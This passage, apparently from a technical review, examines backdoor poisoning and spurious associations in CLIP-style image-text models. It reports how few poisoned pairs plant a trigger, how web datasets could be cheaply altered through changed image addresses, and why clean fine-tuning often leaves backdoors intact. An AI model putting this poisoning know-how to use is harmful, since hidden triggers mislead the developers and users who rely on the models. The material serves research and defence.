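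Carlini and colleagues also used 1,000 altered pictures to make an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe. This worked more than 90% of the time, perhaps because the filter has only two possible answers rather than 1,000. Neither test used a trigger that works on new pictures, so the LAION-400M results don't show how many pairs a backdoor would need at that scale.

Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours for each CC3M model and about 600 for each YFCC model, so training 32 models on hundreds of millions of pairs would be very expensive. Many researchers instead add the association by fine-tuning a published model. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model, which had trained on 400 million pairs, on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The attack success rate was 94.6%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. Verma and colleagues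 fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on six million pairs with 3,000 poisoned ones and reached an attack success rate of 99%.

A model's long training on ordinary data evidently doesn't protect it from a backdoor planted by later data. But these results are weak evidence about the effect of poisoned pairs among the original 400 million. The 1,500 pairs were 0.3% of the fine-tuning set and less than 0.0004% of all the pairs the model trained on. They also came in the last stage of training, so no ordinary training followed that might have counteracted them. The 2026 experiments of Xiang and colleagues and of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, described earlier, have the same limitation because they also plant backdoors in pretrained CLIP models.

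### Larger models

In the earlier results of Carlini and Terzis, models with one million parameters learned no backdoor, while those with 30 million consistently learned a strong one. With five million, some models had a z-score of 5.4 and others only 0.3, despite being trained the same way. This suggests that a model near the minimum size needed to learn the association learns it either almost fully or hardly at all. The outcome may depend on chance, such as the starting weights or the order of the data.

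The trend may not continue beyond 30 million parameters, the largest size tested. Yang and colleagues found little difference among three CLIP image encoders, but all three had completed their normal training before the poisoned pairs were introduced. In the detection tests by Huang and colleagues, a label-consistent trigger worked far less often with the ViT-B/16 encoder than with the smaller ResNet-50. The type of encoder and the amount of data it needs can apparently matter more than its size. When the trigger was an ordinary patch with false captions, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time with both encoders, so a larger encoder offers no obvious protection.

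### Associations in the text encoder

Poisoned pairs can also change how a model encodes text. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs in which 125 pairs, or 0.08%, matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. When they searched for images using new captions about sheep, the poisoned model ranked an aeroplane among the first five results for 86.4% of the captions. Ordinary searches worked almost as well as with a clean model, with the right picture in the top ten 96.8% of the time, compared with 97.1%.

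To find out which encoder had learned the association, they repeated the fine-tuning with one or both encoders frozen.

| Encoder that could change | Aeroplane ranked first | Aeroplane in the top ten | Average rank of the first aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.0% | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Image only | 20.0% | 92.0% | 3.0 |
| Text only | 25.6% | 91.2% | 3.5 |
| Neither | 0% | 3.2% | 47.9 |

Either encoder could learn most of the association when it was the only one trained. When both were trained, the image embeddings differed more from those of a clean model than the text embeddings did. These results are compatible with the earlier argument that a shared patch mainly changes the image encoder, because that argument concerns pictures with little in common besides the patch. Here the pictures all show aeroplanes and the captions all mention sheep, so training can move either group's embeddings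 towards the other's.

Yang and colleagues also tried all combinations of 20 classes and found that pictures of people were the hardest to tie to other captions. They attribute this to the many photographs in other classes that happen to include people, such as a picture of a chair with someone sitting on it. Such pairs continue to link pictures of people with their usual captions, which counteracts the poisoned pairs in a way that doesn't happen with a rare patch.

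These pairs change the meaning of a whole class of captions instead of adding a trigger phrase. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when trigger phrases were planted during pretraining, up to 98.68% of searches with the trigger returned a picture of the target class first. It also reports that wrong captions for single chosen images succeeded up to 95.83% of the time.

### Could someone alter a real dataset?

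All these experiments assume that poisoned pairs reach the training set. Carlini and colleagues examined whether this is realistic for ten web datasets. Maintainers usually distribute such datasets as lists of image addresses with captions, so the image at an address can change between listing and download. At 2023 prices, an outsider could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in the similar COYO-700M, for about $60. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, 40 times as many as in the researchers' training test. The outsider could change only the images, but that test had worked with the original captions.

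Carlini and colleagues didn't alter any public dataset. They searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone else had done so in this way and found none. They could compare current pictures with the originals for CC3M, but for LAION-400M they had only the original CLIP embeddings and inspected a sample of the sites with changed pictures. A large attack of this kind is therefore unlikely in the versions they checked, but the search could easily have missed a small one.

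After researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one pixel does. Anyone who downloads one of these datasets can now discard pictures that don't match their hashes. But many pictures change for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million or so. It would also accept any picture that someone had altered before the maintainers first collected it.

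## Associations that nobody planted

Even untampered web datasets contain repeated pictures, printed names and objects against their usual backgrounds. A model can lower its contrastive loss by using these patterns, just as it can by using a planted patch. Accidental cues are harder to study, though, because nobody knows them in advance and many carry some real information.

### The birthday cake in CC3M

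Huang and colleagues ranked the images in the unpoisoned CC3M dataset by outlier score and went through the top of the list by hand. Besides placeholders for missing pictures, they found 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

Judging by the gradient formula, the placeholders' contributions to the gradient should mostly cancel, because each placeholder kept the caption of the picture it replaced and those captions have little in common. The cake pictures share one caption, so their contributions should add up. There are also more than twice as many cake pictures as the 300 planted pairs that were enough for a backdoor in the same dataset. With batches of 1,024, a cake picture appears about once every three batches.

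To test whether the cake acts as a trigger, Huang and colleagues ran the trigger reconstruction described earlier on two models with ResNet-50 image encoders, using the cake caption as the target. They had trained one model themselves on CC3M. The other came from the open-source project OpenCLIP and was trained on CC12M, a larger web collection. Both searches produced a cake pattern. When added to ImageNet test images, the patterns had attack success rates of 92.38% on the CC3M model and 98.92% on the CC12M model.

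These rates are less convincing than they look, because the search started from a cake picture that covered the whole photograph. A penalty pushed the mask to shrink over the next 250 steps, but Huang and colleagues don't report how much of the photograph the final pattern covers. If the pattern covers most of the photograph, any good model should classify the image as "cake".

Their control, the search for a great white shark pattern, was also a harder task. ImageNet has no class for birthday cakes, so they presumably added the cake caption to the list of class texts, where no other text was closely similar. The list also includes the tiger shark and the hammerhead, so a pattern could move pictures most of the way to the great white shark text and the model could still label them as one of the other sharks.

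The result on OpenCLIP's model is also hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues give a count of the cake pictures for CC3M (798) but none for CC12M. The pictures may be common in CC12M too, or the search may work on models that have seen few of them. Removing the cake pictures from CC3M, retraining and repeating the search would help to decide between these explanations. Huang and colleagues had already retrained models for another experiment after removing the 10% of images with the highest outlier scores, which probably included most of the cakes. Running the search on one of those models would have taken little extra work.

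The association doesn't meet the evidence condition for being spurious, because the captions are true and a cake in a picture is good evidence of a cake. At most, the model gives real evidence too much weight, as with the apple labelled "iPod". The association could meet the condition if the model were responding to something narrower, such as the flat drawing style of an icon, which could appear in a picture of anything. It is well established that the picture recurs with one caption, and likely that the models learned the pairing, but it is not yet known whether the picture works like a planted trigger.

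### Written words

Packaging, book covers and shop signs display names, and people who caption photographs of them tend to repeat those names. Such a name is a nearly ideal cue for the contrastive loss because it appears in both the image and the caption, and is often rare enough to distinguish that caption from every other one in the batch. The handwritten digits that Bleeker and colleagues added to both images and captions were an extreme version of such a cue.

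A planted patch is tied to one concept, but a model that learns to match writing in images with the same words in captions can do this for any word it can read, even a word on an unrelated object.

*From What to How* (2025) looked for such faults in CLIP by identifying internal components that contribute more than expected to confident predictions of an ImageNet class. People then inspected what those components respond to and found more than 220 failures of four kinds: class names with several meanings, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and spurious visual cues. For each failure, the paper measured how well a model's scores separate real pictures of the class from the misleading ones.

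CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual cues, but significantly worse at handling misleading text in images and ambiguous class names. Larger CLIP models did better overall, and more detailed class prompts also helped, particularly against misleading text. The comparison with linear classifiers isn't entirely fair, because many of the misleading images came from a search for CLIP's failures. Still, training only on class labels does little to teach a classifier to read, so it is plausible that text really does mislead CLIP more.

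### Backgrounds and the CounterAnimal benchmark

CounterAnimal, which Wang, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether CLIP models depend on the background behind an animal. Its natural photographs of 45 animal classes are divided into a common set and a counter set. The counter set is meant to show the animals against less typical backgrounds, and the drop in accuracy from the common set to the counter set is supposed to measure how much a model relies on the typical ones.

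All the CLIP models in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) had a gap of more than five percentage points, but backgrounds may not be the cause in every case. The paper also classifies the object separately from its surroundings, which should close a gap caused by backgrounds. For two of the models the gap hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for the other.

*Concept Regions Matter* criticises the benchmark more broadly. It says the two sets were divided by CLIP's own accuracy, so some gap for CLIP models is built in. The sets also differ in more than background, such as in the poses of the birds in the flamingo class. A model can fail on the counter set because an animal is shown from an unusual side, or succeed on the common set because it recognised the water and ignored the bird.

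### Locating the evidence for a wrong answer

To separate these causes, *Concept Regions Matter* measures which part of a picture supports the model's answer. A vision transformer divides the picture into small square patches, each with its own embedding. The method groups patches with similar embeddings into a handful of regions, then prevents the model from using one region at a time. If the similarity between the picture and the predicted class is s normally and s_k without region k, the region's weight is

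$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

A separate segmentation model marks the foreground and background. The method counts a wrong answer as background-driven if the heavily weighted regions overlap more with the background than with the foreground. For the remaining errors, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 encoder mislabeled 32.1% of CounterAnimal's common set and 46.6% of its counter set, a gap of 14.5 points. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the common set and 7.26% in the counter set, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures. By this measure, the background explains only about 1.4 of the 14.5 points. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar-looking classes.

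But the measure probably understates the role of backgrounds. It looks for backgrounds that support the wrong class, but the absence of a familiar background can also cause errors. Suppose snow normally increases a picture's similarity to "polar bear". Without snow, that similarity falls, and the name of a similar-looking animal may score higher. The method then attributes the error to a confusion between similar classes, because the evidence for the wrong answer is in the animal's body, even though the model would have been right with snow in the picture. The method also counts nearby objects, such as a bucket, as foreground, so its background figures include scenery but not all the things that tend to appear with an object.

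Waterbirds, an older test, avoids the problem of similar classes. Its composite pictures show birds in front of either land or water, and the model only has to choose between "landbird" and "waterbird". According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds in front of water but 70.1% in front of land, and 99.1% of landbirds in front of land but 90.5% in front of water. These drops are strong evidence that the background affects the answer. The class names may exaggerate the effect, though, since "waterbird" contains "water" and could match a picture of a lake with no bird in it.

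### Eighteen models on COVAR

*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces a benchmark, COVAR, which changes one factor at a time. COVAR starts with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model places each object in front of 20 backgrounds, from a snowy landscape to a living room. Further edits change the viewpoint, shrink the object, or flip, rotate, shift or crop the picture, for a total of 396,000 images.

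Replacing only the background lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 points compared with the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Some of the loss may come from the editing, which can leave visible traces or damage the object. Comparing edited pictures that have usual backgrounds with edited pictures that have unusual ones would help to separate the effect of the editing from that of the background.

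The model's most frequent labels for each background are more direct evidence of an association. It tended to give pictures with railway tracks labels such as "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever object they showed. In one example, the model correctly labelled an elephant on a railway track, but when the elephant was smaller, it labelled the picture "freight car". In another, it labelled a spider on a beach a crab, the same mistake that Ma and colleagues found with a different set of pictures.

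The table shows eight of the 18 models. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. All figures except those in the last column are for pictures with new backgrounds. The share of all pictures is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors.

| Model and training data | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven, % of errors | Background-driven, % of all pictures | % of errors with a shrunken object |
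|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 30.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 | 50.7 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 32.7 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 57.5 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 33.6 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14, WebLI | 63.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 42.3 |
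| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32, WebLI | 54.8 | 36.0 | 16.3 | 45.7 |

Shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors caused by the background in most models, which makes sense because the background then fills more of the picture. Changing the viewpoint also added many errors, but the background caused few of them.

*Concept Regions Matter* concludes that larger models still rely on backgrounds. The share of errors driven by backgrounds is slightly higher for the very large ViT-bigG than for OpenAI's much smaller ViT-B/16. But ViT-bigG makes fewer errors in total, so background-driven errors affect slightly fewer of its pictures. The paper also claims that carefully selected training data reduces the problem, but the evidence for this is weak. Among the ViT-L/14 models, the share with new backgrounds was 15.7% after training on the filtered DataComp set and 16.9% after training on LAION-2B,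 while the worst result for small objects came from a DataComp model.

Patch size seems to matter more, at least among the DataComp and SigLIP 2 models. With patches 32 pixels wide, a small object may fill only a few patches, so the model gets little detail about it.

All four SigLIP 2 encoders in the test had a background share between 19.8% and 36.0%, and only one of the other 14 models exceeded 18%. This matters because SigLIP 2 is widely used in multimodal language models. The original SigLIP did about as well as the CLIP models, and SigLIP 2 differs from it in several ways, so the result isn't evidence against the sigmoid loss.

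### Why detailed captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that contrastive training discourages reliance on backgrounds when the captions are detailed, although the benchmark results might suggest otherwise. They compare it with supervised training, which uses class labels alone.

Suppose nearly all training pictures of cows show grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows differ in colour, shape and pose. A supervised classifier only has to predict the label "cow", and grass predicts it more reliably than the cows' varied appearance does. A contrastive model has to match each picture to its own caption. If the captions describe the cows, the differences between cows help the model tell the pictures apart, and the grass does not.

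Their linear model shows the size of the effect. In it, the similarity between an image and a text is a weighted sum of products of their features, and each weight is the covariance of the two features in the training data. Let c measure how cow-like the animal is, with a mean of 1 for cows, −1 for other animals, and a variance of σ² within each group. Let g be about 1 with grass and −1 without, and let p be the share of training pictures in which the grass matches the animal. For a class text that describes only the animal, the evidence for "cow" is then

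$$(1+\sigma^2)\,c+(2p-1)\,g$$

and the model answers "cow" if the sum is positive. With σ = 1 and p close to 1, this is roughly 2c + g. If c is normally distributed, the model recognises about 93% of cows on grass and 69% of cows elsewhere. If each training caption gives only the class, the covariance of c with the text falls from 2 to 1 and the sum becomes c + g. The model then recognises only half of the cows without grass. Xue and colleagues conclude that contrastive training has no advantage in robustness when captions are merely labels.

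Captions that mention details outside the main class can also help a model learn other classes. If every picture in the tree class has green leaves, a classifier trained on labels can't tell the tree from its leaves. A contrastive model can learn that trees don't need leaves from a picture of a wolf with a bare tree in the background, if the caption mentions the tree. A classifier can't learn this from the same picture if its only label is "wolf", because the label leaves out the tree.

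The formula is also consistent with the benchmark failures, because the grass keeps a positive weight even with ideal captions, and the model recognizes cows less well without it. The theory predicts only that contrastive models rely on backgrounds less than supervised classifiers do. It also assumes linear encoders, a simplified loss and captions that describe what varies about the cow, while a typical web caption may be little more than "cow in a field". Xue and colleagues report supporting experiments with CLIP models trained on MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions. However, they acknowledge that an earlier study by Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its diverse training images and found that the loss and the text contributed little.

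For written words, detailed captions should have the opposite effect. Grass gets its weight in the formula only through its correlation with cows, because the class text doesn't mention it, whereas a written name matches the class text directly. That match gets stronger the more faithfully captions repeat what is printed on objects, which fits the finding that CLIP is misled less by visual cues than by writing.

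### Symbols on chest X-rays

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) directly compares the two kinds of training on chest X-rays. Palepu and Beam added symbols to the X-rays to imitate the marks that hospitals leave on scans. They expected a contrastive model to ignore marks that the radiologists' reports never mention.

Each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, had its own symbol. Of the training images, 81% got the symbols for the findings they showed, 9% got the symbols for the findings they didn't show, and 10% got none. A contrastive model learned from these images and the unchanged reports, while a supervised network with the same type of image encoder learned from labels for the five findings.

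One test set had no symbols. In a second, the symbol for a finding appeared on every image with that finding, and in a third, it appeared only on images without the finding. The table gives the average AUC. AUC is the probability that an image with the finding scores higher than one without it. The last two rows show the models after supervised fine-tuning on a small set of X-rays without symbols.

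| Model trained with symbols | No symbols | Symbols match | Symbols mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Contrastive, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Contrastive, fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The supervised network almost always followed the symbols, and 100 passes through the clean images hardly changed that. Before fine-tuning, the contrastive model wasn't much better. Its AUC of 0.165 was far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the symbol usually affected its predictions more than the disease did. The two models differed greatly only after fine-tuning, and even then misleading symbols considerably reduced the contrastive model's accuracy.

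The reports never mention the symbols, but they do mention the findings that the symbols stand for, so a symbol can help reduce the contrastive loss by predicting those words. The reports also contain details that the symbols don't predict. Matching those details requires using the lungs in the image, which may be why the contrastive model learned more features that it could use without the symbols.

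The comparison is limited because the contrastive model also learned to match two altered copies of each image, so its loss wasn't purely image-text. Most of its text encoder also stayed frozen. Palepu and Beam point out that their symbols were more strongly tied to the findings than marks in ordinary data would be.

### Does contrastive training help or hurt?

Other comparisons with supervised models disagree, partly because they measure different things. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, added random noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture. If noise on the surroundings lowers a model's accuracy, the model must have been using them. They combined the accuracy with noisy surroundings, C, and the accuracy with a noisy object, S, into one score:

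$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{C-S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{C+S}{2}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for a model with that average accuracy, so a model doesn't score well merely because it tolerates noise. With C at 60% and S at 40%, the score is 0.2. Of 42 models, zero-shot CLIP models with vision transformers had the lowest scores, so they relied least on the object. Singla and colleagues suspect that the text side adds more spurious cues. But transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks 0.41, so the architecture probably accounts for part of CLIP's poor result.

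Results on natural photographs suggest the opposite. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the pictures in each ImageNet class by how strongly they show features that merely accompany the object. It then measures how far a model's accuracy on the lowest-ranked pictures differs from what its accuracy on the highest-ranked ones would predict. By this measure, CLIP's robustness fell significantly when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels replaced zero-shot classification. The image encoder was the same, so training on the labels must have led the new classifier to put more weight on the accompanying features. This agrees with the theory of Xue and colleagues, who argue that the robustness advantage depends on zero-shot use.

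Training on captions probably reduces reliance on visual cues compared with training on labels, but how much depends on the captions, the architecture and how people use the model. The failures on Waterbirds and COVAR show that a good deal of reliance remains. Written words are an exception, because the supervised classifier relies on them less.

### How these cases differ from planted ones

Snow appears in a vast number of pictures, and the many that show skiers, mountains or dogs weaken its association with polar bears. A planted patch has no such counterexamples, because it appears in a few hundred pairs that all support the same false link. In the earlier examples, snow made a polar bear 18 times as likely as usual, while the patch made the word "banana" 5,000 times as likely. If captions always mentioned the bears, then in an ideal model with 1/τ at 100, snow would raise the cosine similarity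 by about 0.03, compared with 0.085 for the patch.

A common cue can still do more damage in ordinary use than a planted one, because it appears in so many pictures. It is also harder to remove from the data. Deleting the patched pairs removes no useful data, but deleting every snowy picture of a polar bear would leave few polar bears. The cue is also sometimes useful. In an example from Singla and colleagues, the flame of a lit match may be so bright that it hides the matchstick and is the best evidence that there is one.

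The birthday cake falls between these extremes. Like a patch, it is rare, nearly uniform and paired with a single caption. But it comes from the web, so other collections may include it too. OpenCLIP's model is possible evidence of this.

Further training on ordinary image-text pairs from the web tends to reinforce accidental associations, because the new data will almost certainly contain more polar bears in snow, more trains on tracks and more boxes with product names on them. The data is very unlikely to contain an experimenter's patch, so it provides no direct evidence for or against a planted association.

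## Why further training on clean pairs often leaves the association in place

One way to repair a poisoned model is *contrastive fine-tuning*, which continues training on pairs known to be clean, using the same loss as in pretraining. This takes much less compute than training from scratch. Bansal and colleagues tried it on four backdoored models, each with a different trigger. They trained both encoders on 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M, about 3.3% of the pretraining set, for ten epochs in batches of 64. The learning rate, which scales each update, peaked at 0.00001, a fiftieth of its peak in pretraining.

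| Trigger | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Estimated fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94 | 99.8 | 19.06 | 18.49 | 0.36 |
| Blended pattern | 99.45 | 99.0 | 18.33 | 17.83 | 0.22 |
| Slight warping | 99.17 | 98.0 | 18.83 | 17.87 | 0.34 |
| Label-consistent patch | 83.58 | 70.12 | 19.33 | 18.43 | 0.45 |

The label-consistent backdoor appears to have weakened far more than the others mostly because of how success is measured. A triggered picture's margin is its similarity to "banana" minus its similarity to the best other class, and the backdoor works when the margin is positive. If margins follow a normal distribution, a success rate of 99.94% puts the average margin 3.24 standard deviations above zero, and a fall of 0.36 standard deviations lowers the success rate by only 0.14 percentage points. The same fall would lower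 a rate of 83.58% to about 73%. The last column of the table gives this estimate for each trigger, in standard deviations. The estimates depend on the assumption of a normal distribution, but they suggest that fine-tuning weakened all four associations slightly and by roughly similar amounts.

### The usual explanation

Bansal and colleagues say that the contrastive loss helps to preserve the alignment between images and text that the model already has. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

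- Clean pairs never contain the trigger, so no example penalises the model's response to it.
- The model already matches most clean pairs well, so the loss on them is low and leaves little to correct.
- Small updates preserve the existing alignment, including the link between the trigger and "banana".

A linear encoder shows what the absence of the trigger does by itself. As in the earlier derivation, the encoder multiplies an image's features h by a matrix W, and each pair changes W by a multiple of g hᵀ, where g is the pull on the image embedding. If the trigger has a feature of its own, it also has its own column in W, which sets how the trigger moves the embedding. That column changes in proportion to

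$$\sum_j g_j\,h_{j,\text{trigger}}$$

In a clean picture, the trigger's feature is zero, so every term in the sum is zero, however strong the pulls are.

Weight decay can still shrink the column. At every step, the optimiser AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, even if the weight has no gradient. Ten epochs of 100,000 pairs in batches of 64 take 15,625 steps. With an assumed decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.00001, the column ends up at

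$$(1-0.00001\times 0.1)^{15{,}625}\approx 0.984$$

of its original size, a loss of about 1.6%. The actual learning rate fell during training, which would roughly halve the loss. Even at the constant rate, halving the column would take about 690,000 steps, or more than 440 epochs.

Reducing the patch's contribution by 1.6% barely changes the picture's embedding. Suppose a dog contributes a vector of length 1 to the embedding, and the patch contributes a perpendicular vector of length 3 that points exactly towards "banana". The picture's cosine similarity to "banana" is then 0.949 before fine-tuning and 0.947 afterwards.

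But the backdoor also depends on the text embedding of "banana". Clean captions can contain that word, so training can rotate its embedding while the trigger's column stays fixed. If the embedding rotated far enough, the backdoor would fail even in this linear model. The absence of the trigger therefore explains the backdoor's survival only if the text embeddings stay roughly in place, which is why the argument also depends on a low loss and small updates.

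The loss on the clean pairs was probably low, because they came from the same dataset as the pretraining pairs and the model had presumably already trained on most of them for 64 epochs. The weights could still move, though, because AdamW rescales the gradients, so even small ones can produce updates of ordinary size. The learning rate limits the size of the updates more directly than a low loss does.

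### Shared features in deep networks

The early layers of a deep network contain filters that respond to edges, noise and texture. The trigger has no separate weights, and a patch may activate many of the filters that ordinary pictures also activate. When training on clean pairs changes those filters, the network's response to the patch changes too.

For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the embedding f of a triggered picture q′ is approximately

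$$\Delta f(q')\approx-\eta\sum_j K(q',q_j)\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial f(q_j)},\qquad K(q',q_j)=J(q')\,J(q_j)^{\top}$$

J(q) is the matrix of derivatives of f(q) with respect to the network's parameters, and ℓ_j is the loss for clean picture q_j. The matrix K measures how much a change made for q_j also affects q′. In the linear encoder, each step shifts the outputs for a picture and its triggered copy by the same amount before rescaling, so the difference between those outputs stays the same. In a deep network, K can differ between the picture and its triggered copy, so the trigger's effect can grow or shrink even though no training picture contains the trigger.

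In some experiments, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean pairs, using the same combination of the contrastive loss and a self-supervised loss with which the models had learned the backdoor. In three runs with different learning rates, the attack success rate fell to a low value partway through training but could rise again later.

They also tried much stronger weight decay on one of these models, adding a penalty on the squared weights at nine strengths, each with eight learning rates. No combination successfully removed the backdoor. In the linear model, a strong penalty should work because it would shrink the trigger's column while the gradients kept rebuilding the columns that clean pictures need. The failure fits the idea that the trigger and ordinary pictures share weights, so the penalty can't shrink the response to one without shrinking the response to the other.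 But this evidence is only indirect, and backdoors learned with the extra self-supervised loss were harder to remove in general.

Verma and colleagues found that a treatment that had otherwise removed the backdoor worked much less well when they left five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 used for fine-tuning. Those five pairs were 0.005% of the data, a tenth of the share used to plant the backdoor. In models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, the attack success rate was still around 30–50% with accuracy at its original level.

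### Supervised fine-tuning on equally clean images

The absence of the trigger from clean pairs cannot be the whole reason the backdoor remains, because fine-tuning on other clean data can nearly eliminate it. Bansal and colleagues also used *supervised fine-tuning*, training the image encoders of the same poisoned models on 50,000 labeled ImageNet photographs, 50 from each class. None of the photographs contained the trigger, yet the attack success rate fell to 0% for the patch, the blended pattern and the warping, and to 0.17% for the label-consistent patch.

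The number of poisoned pairs in pretraining made no real difference. With 75, 300 and 1,500 pairs, the rates after supervised fine-tuning were 0.15%, 0.13% and 0%. These rates are close to chance. The classifiers were right about 41% of the time, and at that accuracy, evenly spread mistakes would assign about 0.06% of the other pictures to "banana".

So the absence of the trigger cannot be the whole explanation. Because the two procedures differed in much more than the loss, comparing them does not show that the contrastive loss protects the backdoor and the classification loss removes it.

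| | Contrastive fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 100,000 pairs from CC3M | 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Updates | 15,625 | about 7,800 |
| Sum of learning rates over all updates | about 0.08 | about 0.39 |
| What trains | both encoders | image encoder and a new classifier |
| Role of the text encoder in the test | supplies the class embeddings | none |
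| Attack success rate for the patch | 99.8% | 0% |

The tenfold difference in peak learning rate is an obvious alternative explanation, since larger updates could overwrite the features that the trigger depends on. Weight decay is a less likely one, because even at the higher rate and an assumed decay of 0.1, it would shrink an unused weight by less than 8%.

### Learning rate or loss?

Several experiments narrow down the explanation, but none is conclusive. Bansal and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning with only 5,000 images, and the attack success rate was still 0% for all four triggers. If they kept the other settings the same, this run took only about 780 updates, and the learning rate was still rising during the first 500. The learning rates for all the updates would then add up to about 0.04, half the sum for contrastive fine-tuning. More total training therefore probably doesn't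 explain why supervised fine-tuning works better, although its individual updates were still larger.

Accuracy in that experiment was only 12–13%, compared with about 41% with 50,000 pictures. Bansal and colleagues suggest *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. On this view, the backdoor disappears along with much else from pretraining. The 41% accuracy doesn't rule out forgetting with the larger set, because it comes from a new classifier trained on the same kind of labels as the test and doesn't show how well the encoder still matches pictures to captions. Pairing the fine-tuned image encoder with the original text encoder would test that.

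Verma and colleagues come closest to testing the learning rate separately. They fine-tuned poisoned models with the contrastive loss alone, on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs, at many learning rates. The attack success rate fell only when accuracy also dropped significantly. The learning rates they list for CC3M range from 0.00001 to 0.004, but these are for runs with the combined loss, and the range for the contrastive loss alone may have been different. The result suggests that fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone can remove a backdoor if the updates are large enough, but that it also removes some of the useful alignment.

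A backdoor can be weakened even at a low learning rate. When Bansal and colleagues added a self-supervised loss and kept the same pairs, learning rate and number of epochs, the attack success rate for the patch was 10.46%, compared with 99.8% without the added loss. This comparison is better controlled than the one with supervised fine-tuning, and it shows that the choice of loss matters at a fixed learning rate. However, the self-supervised loss also uses distorted copies of the images, so the model may be training on some distortions that resemble the trigger.

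The association may persist more because the embeddings stay close to the old ones than because each update is small. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) kept the contrastive loss on clean pairs but added a term that pushes the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, and the attack success rate for a patch fell from 99.2% to 6.3%. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning has no such term, so once the clean pairs match well, nothing in the loss pushes the embeddings away from the old ones.

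Another experiment by Verma and colleagues suggests that a classification loss may not be enough to remove a backdoor. They added such a loss to the contrastive and self-supervised losses. In one version, a strong SigLIP model assigned each picture to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the poisoned image encoder learned to predict those assignments. This resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that the model also had to keep matching pictures to captions. They tried nine learning rates and eight weights for the added loss, but none successfully removed the backdoor. The model had again been pretrained with a self-supervised loss, which may explain the failure. Supervised fine-tuning may also work partly because it lets the model lose its old alignment between pictures and captions.

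Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always work either. In the chest X-ray experiments, it did little to stop the supervised network from following misleading symbols, but it helped the contrastive model considerably. The supervised network was fine-tuned on the task it had already learned, much as a poisoned CLIP model is in contrastive fine-tuning, while classification was new to the contrastive model. This suggests that an association survives more easily when fine-tuning repeats the original task, perhaps because the model has to change less.

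Researchers could separate the causes by fine-tuning copies of the same poisoned encoder on the same pictures, testing each loss at the same set of learning rates. Comparing attack success rates at equal clean accuracy would show whether the classification loss removes the backdoor more selectively or just does more damage overall.

### When the image encoder stays frozen

The other major difference between the two procedures is that one drops the text encoder. The effect of this is easier to test, because a linear probe also drops the text encoder but leaves the image encoder unchanged. The attack success rate was still 89.81% with the probe that Bansal and colleagues fitted on clean pictures. Dropping the text encoder therefore explains at most a small part of the fall to 0%, and the rest must come from changes to the image encoder.

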